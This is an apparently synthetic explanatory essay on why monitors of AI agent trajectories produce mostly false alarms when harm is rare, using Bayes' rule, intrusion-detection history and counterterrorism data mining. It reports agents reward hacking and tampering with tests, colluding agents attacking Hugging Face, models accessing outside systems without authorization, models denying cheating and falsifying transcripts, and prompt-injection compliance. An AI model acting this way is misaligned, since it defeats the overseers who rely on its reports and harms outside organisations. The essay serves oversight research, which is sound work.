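# Base rates and false alarms when monitoring AI agents for rare harmful plans

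## Why an accurate monitor can still be wrong about almost every flag

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using software tools. It opens a file or runs a command, looks at the result and picks the next step, and it may repeat this for hours. Anthropic defines agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The full record of a run is a trajectory, also called a "transcript" or "trace" (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*). It contains the instructions, every tool call with its result, and the model's written reasoning where that is visible.

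Developers have reason to check these records, because an agent asked to repair a program could also plant a back door in it, and its final message to the user would look normal. But there are far too many trajectories for people to read. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI ran tens of millions of internal coding trajectories through its monitoring system in five months.

A monitor is a program, usually a language model, that reads a trajectory and scores how likely it is to be harmful. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) built monitors from only a model and a prompt. The monitor receives the user's messages, the tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's private reasoning. It writes an explanation and then a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the monitor flags the trajectory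 for a closer look. A flag on a harmless trajectory is a false alarm.

### One action or a whole trajectory

Some safeguards judge a single action at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks each action before it happens. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Judging single actions suits mishaps like those in Anthropic's internal incident log, because one command is enough to show the problem. In that log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. A mistaken block also does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way or asks the user.

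A harmful plan can be hard to detect when each early step looks defensible on its own. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), half of the 1,000 short trajectories have an unethical aim hidden in this way. In one about university admissions, the steps include publishing the criteria, revising the weights in the scoring rubric and discussing how well applicants fit with faculty members. Any admissions office does these things, but here they prepare for pre-selecting candidates tied to particular professors. A monitor that checks only one step will find nothing wrong, so it has to judge the whole trajectory.

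A false-positive rate per action can't be compared with a false-positive rate per trajectory, because a monitor that checks each action has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm during a long run. From here on, the unit is the whole trajectory.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a company puts a million trajectories through a monitor and ten of them are harmful. (The ten is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.) The monitor flags nine of the ten. It also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Every trajectory then lands in one of four cells:

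| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,990 | 989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all trajectories that are harmful, which in this table is 10 in a million, or 0.001%. Recall is the share of harmful trajectories that the monitor flags, 9 out of 10. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that it flags, 10,000 out of 999,990, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged trajectories that are harmful, 9 out of 10,009, or about 0.09%. A reviewer who opens a random flag therefore has roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a harmful trajectory.

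Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one column, so a tester can use any mix of harmful and harmless cases and get the same answer. (AUROC, a common summary score for monitors, has the same property.) Precision is calculated along the top row, which combines both columns, so it depends on the proportion of cases that are harmful. The monitor above would have a precision of 98.9% on a test set that is half harmful, 48% if one trajectory in a hundred were harmful, and 8% if one in a thousand were.

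Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here because a program that never flags anything scores 99.999%, higher than this monitor's 99.0%.

### Bayes' rule, and the same thing in odds

Bayes' rule is the general formula for turning "how often do harmful trajectories get flags?" into "how often are flagged trajectories harmful?":

P(harmful | flag) = P(harmful) × P(flag | harmful) / P(flag)

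The left side is precision. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. A fraction b × r of all trajectories is both harmful and flagged. A fraction (1 − b) × f is harmless and flagged. Those two groups make up all the flags, so their sum is P(flag), and

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

With the numbers above, precision is 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.0099999), or 0.09% again. The second term in the denominator is about 1,100 times the first, so it makes up nearly all of the total. Perfect recall would add a single true flag and raise precision from 0.09% to 0.10%, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it.

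The odds version is easier to do in one's head. Divide the probability that a flagged trajectory is harmful by the probability that it is harmless. P(flag) cancels, leaving

odds after a flag = b / (1 − b) × r / f

The first factor is the prior odds that a trajectory is harmful, before anyone has looked at it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a harmful trajectory is to be flagged than a harmless one. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, defines it the same way for medical tests, as the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, and notes that prevalence does not affect it.

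In the example, the prior odds of harm are 1 to 99,999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. A flag multiplies the odds by 90, which raises them to about 1 to 1,111. The flag is substantial evidence, but harm remains unlikely because the prior odds were so low.

For a flag to be as likely right as wrong, the likelihood ratio has to be 99,999, enough to cancel the prior odds of 1 to 99,999. With recall at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.9 / 99,999, or about 9 in a million. Even at that rate, which is about 1,100 times lower than the example's original 1%, half the flags would be wrong on average.

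Published tests don't come close to requiring this. Storf and colleagues write that even a slightly imprecise monitor would overwhelm human auditors when scheming (an agent covertly pursuing goals of its own) is rare. They therefore tuned their monitors for performance at low false-positive rates, but their measure counts every rate under 20% as low.

Human experts can have small likelihood ratios too. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a skilled researcher stand in for a misaligned AI, carrying out ten AI safety projects honestly and then again with deliberate sabotage. Twenty-five auditors, with AI help and 90 minutes per record, tried to identify the sabotaged work. If an estimated chance of sabotage of 54% or more counts as a flag, they flagged 51% of audits of sabotaged work and 31% of audits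 of honest work, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. In an even mix of the two, 62% of these flags would be right. Shenoy and colleagues also considered a sabotage rate of 1%, which is still a thousand times the base rate in the million-trajectory example. Using a nearly identical cutoff of 50%, they calculated that about 1.6% of flags would be right.

### The base-rate fallacy

People consistently overestimate the chance that a positive result is correct when the thing being tested for is rare. This is an example of the base-rate fallacy, which is judging how likely something is from the evidence at hand while ignoring how common it was to begin with. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) describes the classic demonstration, from a study of physicians in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physicians were asked how likely someone who tests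 positive is to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2%, because for every sick person, about fifty healthy people also test positive. Only 18% of the physicians gave that answer, while 45% said 95%.

People get the 95% by subtracting 5 from 100. They read "5% of healthy people test positive" as "5% of people who test positive are healthy", which swaps a column of the table for a row. An engineer makes the same mistake by reasoning that a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate must be right about 99% of its flags. People also misjudge real tests. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the precision of screening mammography at 70–80%, when it was 7.8%.

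Psychologists disagree about why this happens. The older explanation was that people judge by resemblance and routinely neglect base rates. Johnson and Tubau report criticism of this as a general account, partly because the errors change with the wording of the question, and some people make the opposite mistake of answering with the base rate alone. Changing the wording can help a lot. When another team stated the disease problem as counts of people (1 in 1,000 is ill, 50 of every 1,000 healthy people test positive), 72% of participants answered correctly.

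That is the high end. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, cite a meta-analysis in which 76% of participants still failed. They gave 329 medical and psychology students the same problem in counts and in odds. For one positive test, 36.2% were right with counts and 21.6% with odds. For two positives in a row, more were right with odds (10.6%) than with counts (4.9%), because a second independent test only requires multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio again. In their problem, the odds of disease start at 10 to 990. One positive test with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises them to 80 to 990, and a second raises them to 640 to 990. A table of counts is therefore probably better for explaining a single flag to a manager. Odds are better for following evidence as it accumulates, though an audience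 can't be expected to do the calculation unaided.

### Axelsson on intrusion detection

This problem arose in computer security a quarter of a century before it arose with AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied Bayes' rule to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, appeared in 2000.

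Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers, a couple of dozen users, and one security officer who probably has other duties. The machines write about 1,000,000 audit records a day. There are one or two attempted intrusions a day (the calculation uses two), and each leaves traces in about ten records. So 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000, which is twice the rate in the million-trajectory example. Grouping the records into events of ten gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions.

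A detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events produces about one false alarm a day alongside the two true ones, so 66% of its alarms are real. (The 1999 version misprints this as "0.66%".) If it catches 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson thought more realistic, the figure is 58%, so missing nearly a third of intrusions makes little difference. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, which most engineers would still be happy to report, there are 100 false alarms a day. Even with perfect detection, only 2% of alarms are then real, and Axelsson expects that people will have stopped caring about them by that point.

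From this Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited far more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions. The number of false alarms is best compared with the number of intrusions expected, because almost any detector looks good when the comparison is with the number of harmless events.

Axelsson compared the target, 70% detection at 1 false alarm per 100,000 events, with published test results. Several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so in this scenario somewhere between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be real. Systems that look for anything unusual did worst. Some that look for known attack patterns came near the target, but Axelsson distrusted the most ambitious of the published tests, a US military evaluation. Its organizers had varied the attacks between training and testing but, as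 far as Axelsson could tell, had left the innocent background traffic much the same, so a detector could do well without being tested on unfamiliar innocent behavior.

Axelsson acknowledges most of the analysis's weaknesses. The intrusion rate is a guess, all intrusions are treated as equally hard to detect, and the assumption that each one spans ten records was made for convenience. The claim that a security officer would start ignoring alarms if half were false was based on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, not on experiments in computer security. These weaknesses don't excuse a detector that misses the requirement by a factor of a thousand. But the required false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 applies to one hypothetical office, so anyone monitoring agents has to redo the calculation with their own numbers. A language model that can interpret the text may well reach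 likelihood ratios that the pattern matchers of 1999 could not, though this would still have to be demonstrated.

### When is a flag worth reading?

A monitor with 0.09% precision can still be useful. It has narrowed the search for nine of the ten harmful trajectories to a set one-hundredth the size of the original. Someone reading at random would go through 900,000 trajectories on average to find those nine, compared with about 10,000 if they read only the flagged ones.

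Whether 10,000 flags is an acceptable number depends on factors outside Bayes' rule, such as review time and the severity of the harm. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per flag, finding each harmful trajectory takes about 185 hours, more than a month of one person's working time. That is well worth it to catch an agent quietly sabotaging the software that oversees other agents, but not to catch one that fudged a test result. The right threshold therefore depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms. A reviewer who has closed a thousand false alarms may also no longer be paying enough attention to recognize a harmful case.

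The odds formula gives two ways to make a larger share of flags correct. One is to raise the likelihood ratio, which at the example's base rate would have to go from 90 to more than 100,000 for most flags to be right. The other is to raise the prior, which doctors call the pretest probability. It equals the prevalence in the population only when the doctor knows nothing yet about the patient, and taking a history changes it before any test. Similarly, some agents, tasks or permissions may carry far more than their share of the risk, and a monitor used on those would start from higher prior odds.

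## Deciding what counts as harmful and estimating how rare it is

Nobody can look up the base rate of harmful behavior, because it depends on the choice of target and unit. The target is the kind of behavior the monitor should find, and the unit determines whether one case is a single step, a trajectory, an agent or a group of agents. Either choice can change the base rate by a factor of a thousand, and when harm is rare, precision changes by almost the same factor.

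### Shortcuts, hijackings and schemes

Agents often take reckless shortcuts, at least in tests, breaking a rule to complete their task. Britain's AI Security Institute counts an agent as cheating if it takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the task's goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute's cheating rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks ranged from 7.8% of runs, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to 14.1%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which uses much longer software projects, 13.8% of 1,300 runs contained an attempt at reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring to get a good score instead of doing the work.

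At these rates the base-rate problem nearly disappears. In the earlier example, only 0.09% of the monitor's flags were correct. If one trajectory in ten were harmful, 91% of its flags would be correct.

Hijacking starts when an outsider plants instructions in a web page or document for an agent to read and follow, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. This is the rate of exposure, and most models ignore most of these instructions. In tests on 13 models, smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time when the page arrived as plain text, but compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. For an agent that reads pages at random, this means one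 obeyed instruction in every 1.6 million to 62 million pages.

That range is very rough. The search covered only known phrasings, and many of the instructions it found were harmless, such as a demand for random numbers. Agents also don't read pages at random, and an attacker who wants to hijack a particular company's agents will put the instruction where those agents are sure to look.

Nobody appears to have published a rate for deliberate scheming. The closest thing to evidence is Anthropic's study of seven trajectories in which its models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, but seven trajectories is a very small sample, and Anthropic chose them for a different reason. Anyone building a monitor for scheming has to guess the base rate, and should check whether the monitor would still be useful if the guess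 is a hundred times too high.

If all three targets share the label "harmful", shortcuts would supply nearly all the cases, and a monitor could have excellent precision and recall without ever having caught a schemer. Each target therefore needs its own base rate and error rates.

### What counts as one case

*BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 trajectories and found reward hacking in 314, or 69%. Those 314 contained 419 separate episodes, because 80 trajectories had more than one. Counting by step would give a much lower rate, since agents usually did legitimate work before they cheated. For example, if each trajectory had 100 steps and each episode took two (both numbers are invented), fewer than 2% of steps would be harmful.

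Repeated episodes in one trajectory add less information than the same number of independent episodes. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of games that they could win by cheating, and kept their memory from one game to the next. A model often took several games to discover the cheat but almost always used it again after the first time, so ten hacks in one trajectory are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

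The same problem came up in the web search. One planted instruction appeared on 548 pages of a single site, while another appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 sites. Khodayari and colleagues concluded that counting sites makes more sense when the site's operator planted the text, because one decision can affect thousands of pages. Counting pages is informative when outsiders planted it, as in job postings, because each page may have a different author.

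Many agent trajectories can likewise belong to one event. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes such a case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, an OpenAI evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from each other, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the order of 1% of trajectories took part, but they count as one attack if the unit is the group. Some of the 700 trajectories may also look fairly innocent on their own, if the agent did little more than pass information to the others.

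For most purposes, the trajectory is the right unit to count, because reviewers open trajectories and precision measures the fraction that were worth opening. Counting independent incidents is better for estimating how often things go wrong.

### Anthropic's two searches

The best public figures for a rare and serious target come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which a model could have reached the internet, looking for unauthorized access to the real systems of outside organizations. It found three incidents. One consisted of four runs that all attacked the same organization, so there were six runs in total, or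 about 1 in 23,500.

This search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic says it relied on an "agentic search", in which AI does the looking, because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search overlooked a set of transcripts where the AI also had internet access, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. A better monitor reading the same pool of transcripts would also have missed the incident, because the pool didn't include that set.

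Anthropic then searched a much broader set of roughly 481 million transcripts, which included many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, as well as training environments and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job). A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those and found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

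| Pool | Transcripts | Runs with unauthorized access | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider scan | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Passed on by the first stage | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Cyber evaluations in the first search | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |

The base rate rises about 2,900-fold from the top row to the bottom row. The example monitor, with its likelihood ratio of 90, would be right on about one flag in 260 in the narrow pool and about one in 760,000 in the wide pool.

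This behavior is so much more common in the narrow pool because cyber evaluations encourage it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that these evaluations reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. The models also ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

An even narrower pool of runs would have an even higher rate. All seven runs took place in environments from one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. When Anthropic later simulated a task of this kind that could not be solved within the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. So 1 in 69 million mostly measures how rarely the circumstances arose, not how likely a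 model is to misbehave in them.

But a monitor with a narrower pool can't catch anything outside it. The fourth incident was outside the pool, and only the wider scan gave Anthropic some assurance that there wasn't a fifth.

These rates are imprecise. A subagent's log is only part of a run, so the rows use slightly different units. The first search also found only three incidents. If they were independent, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about a fifth of the observed rate to about three times that rate. The wider scan looked for internet access, so its first stage could have missed an agent that planted a flaw in its own company's code.

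### What finding nothing proves

For many targets a search will turn up no cases at all. That doesn't show that the base rate is zero, but it does limit how high the base rate can be. Suppose that N trajectories are independent, a fraction b of them is harmful, and the monitor catches every harmful one. The chance of finding none is (1 − b)^N, which for small b is close to e^(−bN). The upper 95% limit is the value of b at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when bN = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, so

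b ≤ 3 / N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of operations without complications. A surgeon with 300 such operations can rule out a complication rate above 1%, but not one of 0.5%. The approximation works for samples larger than about 30.

Real monitors miss some cases. If recall is r, the chance that a given trajectory is both harmful and caught is b × r, which takes the place of b in the derivation:

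b ≤ 3 / (rN)

Disease surveys use the same product. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates the expected number of true positives as sample size times prevalence times the test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall). Its shortcut for an upper limit takes the number of positives, R, and adds a multiple of √R. This fails when R is zero, because the upper limit on prevalence would also be zero if the test never gives false positives.

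Suppose a company's monitor reads a million trajectories and reviewers confirm no harmful ones. If the monitor has perfect recall, the base rate is at most 3 in a million. If its recall is 30%, the base rate could be as high as 10 in a million, the same as in the earlier example, so a company with that base rate could have found nothing. If its recall is 3%, the limit is 100 in a million.

Epidemiologists plan studies this way. The protocol for *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, an English coronavirus survey, assumed that its swab test would detect 65% of infections. By its calculation, 476 negative tests in a district would rule out a prevalence above 1.2%. The formula here gives a slightly tighter limit of 1.0%.

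For agents, r has to cover the whole process, not only the monitor. Suppose 90% of harmful trajectories are in the pool, the monitor flags 90% of those, and a reviewer recognizes half of the flagged ones, which is roughly the rate at which auditors flagged sabotaged work in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment. Then r is about 0.4, and finding no harm in a million trajectories is consistent with a base rate of up to 7.4 in a million.

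Nobody knows r for something that has never turned up. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients the study followed and for how long. There is some basis for an answer with a familiar disease such as polio, because doctors know what it looks like and roughly how many infections cause no symptoms. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* estimates how likely surveillance would have been to find wild polio in Nigeria, and uses that to calculate how likely it was that the country had eliminated it.

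Developers have no set of real scheming cases to learn from, so they have to measure recall on synthetic attacks, which are trajectories they construct to contain harmful behavior. Real schemers may behave differently. If recall (r) is 80% on synthetic attacks but 8% on real ones, the calculated upper limit on the rate of scheming is ten times too low. If the monitor can't detect a certain kind of scheming at all, r is zero for that kind, and no number of unflagged trajectories can show how rare it is.

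Anthropic's wider scan provides little evidence about scheming. With N = 481 million and no cases found, the simple rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 160 million, but the scan's recall (r) for schemes that don't involve the internet is unknown and could be close to zero. An honest summary would give the limit for several values of r and explain which of those values the tests support.

### When the past is a poor guide

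A measured base rate is specific to the models, tools and tasks it was measured on. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three of the five models cheated in the games with persistent memory and the other two never did. In Anthropic's simulations, the rate was 80% for one model and 30% for its successors, which shows that an upgrade can lower the rate, though an upgrade could also raise it.

How often agents cheat depends as much on the task as on the model. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gave 17 models 38 tasks each without telling them to cheat. They cheated in 30.5% of attempts at research pipelines and 2.9% of attempts at more specific tasks. At those rates, if a company increased the share of research work from 10% to 50%, its overall cheating rate would rise from 5.7% to 16.7% without any change to the model.

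New tools can make a harm possible for the first time. Years of clean records from agents without an internet connection can't be used to predict what the same agents would do with one. Sometimes nobody realizes that a tool has this effect. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a shared store of software packages, which they needed for ordinary installations.

Outsiders change their behavior too. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that malicious instructions on web pages increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

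The rule of three also assumes independent cases. Agents may be less independent than patients, because many can run on the same model and react to the same situation in the same way. A failure may therefore appear in hundreds of trajectories at once. If a million clean trajectories cover only 1,000 distinct situations, and every copy behaves identically in each, the effective N is 1,000. The upper limit is then 0.3% of situations, which is a thousand times weaker than 3 in a million. Real copies vary somewhat, so the actual limit lies between these two figures, but we probably learn more from a thousand new kinds of task than from another million runs of the old ones.

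### Labeling intent

All of these calculations assume that someone can tell whether a trajectory is harmful. A trajectory records what an agent did and wrote, but the agent's motive has to be inferred. Anthropic changed its interpretation of one set of trajectories within about six weeks. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that claim, writing that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from Claude's own statements.

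In one experiment, researchers took the results that Claude Mythos 5 had received from its tools and showed them to fresh copies of the model, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly recognized about 1% of the evidence as real. It could evidently recognize real systems but rarely did so during its task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading. Other judges might call it willful blindness or a mistake, depending on how strict they are.

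Asking the model doesn't settle the matter. When researchers replayed another incident and asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had given the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that it had no authorization. Axios reports that models in the British tests often didn't admit to cheating when questioned afterward.

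The choice of label changes the count. If the label is unauthorized access, all six runs found in Anthropic's first search count, or 1 in 23,500. If the agent must also have continued after recognizing in its reasoning that the target was real, only the four Opus 4.7 runs clearly qualify, or 1 in 35,000. If the agent must have had a goal of its own, none qualify. Counts can differ just as much between labels that don't consider motive. In *SWE-Marathon*, 13.8% of runs contained an attempt to exploit the scoring and 10.2% submitted work that contained the exploit, but none earned a reward that way.

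Labeling the act is usually more reliable. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts it as reward hacking when an agent tampers with the tests for its code, even if the final answer is correct, but not when it only reads the test files. Two reviewers can apply a rule like that and agree. They will also need evidence from outside the trajectory. About half of the annotators' notes discussed in *BenchShield* concern attempts based on a wrong idea of how the scoring worked, and the annotators could judge those attempts only because separate scoring records had survived. The trajectory may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

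But scheming is defined by its motive, so labeling the act can't fully replace labeling intent. Forgetting a security check in a login routine is a common bug, but an agent could also leave the check out on purpose as sabotage, and the two trajectories may be identical. Reviewers should be free to answer "can't tell", which makes the base rate a range. A company that finds 2 clear cases and 18 ambiguous ones in a million trajectories has a base rate between 2 and 20 in a million, not counting any its monitor missed.

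## Choosing what to look for: lessons from data mining for terrorists

Once a company has chosen a target, it has to decide what its monitor should look for. The US government had the same problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It wanted to find a few people planning an attack among nearly 300 million who weren't, and it had very few past attacks to learn from.

Pattern-based search compares everyone's records with a profile of the target, without a prior suspect. If nobody can write such a profile, anomaly detection can flag whatever is unusual instead. Lead-based search starts from a specific suspect or event and follows its connections.

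### What the United States tried

The best-known program, Total Information Awareness, belonged to DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and never got beyond research. *Total Information Awareness Programs* (Belasco, 2003) describes an office under a retired admiral, John Poindexter, that was combining new tools to detect and anticipate attacks. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) put the funding for 2003 to 2005 at about $54 million. DARPA had changed "Total" to "Terrorism" because some people thought the system would keep dossiers on citizens. One goal was to have patterns that covered at least 90% of all known foreign terrorist attacks, and to alert analysts even when a pattern matched only in part. This is a goal for recall on past attacks, and the same list of goals sets no limit on false alarms.

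The program also had a lead-based project, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, which was to start from people, places or organizations already under suspicion and look for worrying patterns among their connections. DARPA reported that the software could tell such patterns from similar legitimate activity, but gave no error rates with that result.

According to the ACLU (2003), a civil liberties organization, Congress banned using the program against Americans in January 2003 and demanded an assessment of how well it was likely to work. In September, Congress ended its funding, largely because of privacy concerns. DARPA said it had used only artificial data and intelligence that the government already held legally, so the program ended without searching the general public's records.

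Beginning in late 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' telephone records in bulk: who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), an analyst could search only for a number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism. The database then returned all numbers within what the NSA called three "hops", meaning that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts of that second group. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three hops would take in about a million numbers. A search that began with one suspect could therefore return a large group in which suspects were again rare.

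After Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013, the intelligence agencies listed 54 success stories for this and another surveillance program. Twelve involved the telephone records. The Board, an independent agency with access to the classified files, sorted those twelve by what the records had contributed, counting some of them more than once:

| Contribution of the telephone records | Cases |
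|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping to set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealing that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's phone records program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The one previously unknown suspect the program identified had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Two of the Board's five members disagreed with the report's conclusions, according to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program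 is illegal and ineffective*, but all five supported ten of its twelve recommendations.

The telephone program was a lead-based search, so its failure does not show that pattern-based search fails. Collecting everyone's records in advance was the part that did not help, though in theory it had two advantages. The NSA kept five years of calls, while telephone companies only had to keep 18 months, and an analyst could see at once that two suspects shared a contact whom nobody had thought to investigate. The Board looked for results that depended on these advantages and found none.

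In 2009, for example, the NSA was watching an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when it intercepted emails asking about the ingredients for explosives. The FBI used a targeted demand for records to identify the sender, Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York, where he planned to bomb the subway. The NSA's bulk telephone records only corroborated information about a conspirator investigators already knew about.

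### Jonas and Harper's argument

*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) makes the fullest case against pattern-based search. Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They objected to using statistics to pick suspects out of the whole population, but not to using computers to bring together information about a suspect.

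The argument against using data mining to find terrorists begins with the shortage of past attacks from which to build a profile. Retailers can study millions of customers, and credit card companies can study thousands of known frauds every year. Terrorists carry out one or two major attacks every few years, each with a different plan. A computer can always find something that a few attackers had in common, but it can't tell whether that was part of the planning or a coincidence.

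Even plentiful examples don't guarantee an accurate profile. Companies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more on predicting who will respond to advertising, yet typically more than 90% of the people they select don't buy anything. This is acceptable because a wasted mailing costs about a dollar.

A search for terrorists covers a vast number of harmless people, and false alarms do serious harm. Jonas and Harper cite the law professor Jeffrey Rosen's example of a system that is 99% accurate. If it were applied to nearly 300 million people to find 19 hijackers, it would flag about 3 million. Each false alarm would subject an innocent person to investigation and leave investigators less time for real leads.

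Anomaly detection doesn't solve this. Everyone is unusual in some way, so it would still raise a flood of false alarms. Terrorists could also act as normally as possible, and then the search might do worse than picking people at random.

The positive half of the argument is about the hijackers Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, whom surveillance placed at a terrorist planning meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. Two months later the CIA learned that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't tell the FBI. An FBI analyst made the connection on August 21, 2001. The FBI then gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never worked on a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. Al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego phone book, and both men had California driver's licenses in their own names.

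These two would have led investigators to others. They stayed in a Maryland hotel room with three more hijackers, and another two had used the same address as al-Hazmi, which makes seven of the 19. Atta, who led the attacks, shared a credit card, a phone number or lodgings with four others. Jonas and Harper list no link between Atta's group and al-Hazmi's, although they write that more links existed. Like the 9/11 Commission, they conclude that detaining the right few might have been enough. They don't claim that investigators could have caught everyone.

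The example leaves out how many other suspects the agencies had, and how many roommates and shared addresses those suspects had. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate what share of such links would have led to a terrorist. But the prior odds that a roommate of a known al-Qaeda associate is a terrorist are certainly far better than 19 in 300 million.

Jonas and Harper also discuss a pattern-based search that Hank Asher, owner of the data company Seisint, ran shortly after the attacks. He looked for people with traits that might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion, and ended up with 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper dismiss the result because more than 99% of the flags were wrong, a share they call the false-positive rate. As defined here, the false-positive rate is 1,195 in about 300 million, or 4 in a million. The search's recall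 was 5 out of 19, so its likelihood ratio is about 66,000, compared with 90 for the example monitor.

Asher designed the search after the attacks, when the hijackers and their methods were already known, and a profile can fit past cases very well without fitting the next one. Jonas and Harper are right that the result, though extraordinary on paper, doesn't show what the same program would have found in August 2001.

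### Schneier's calculation

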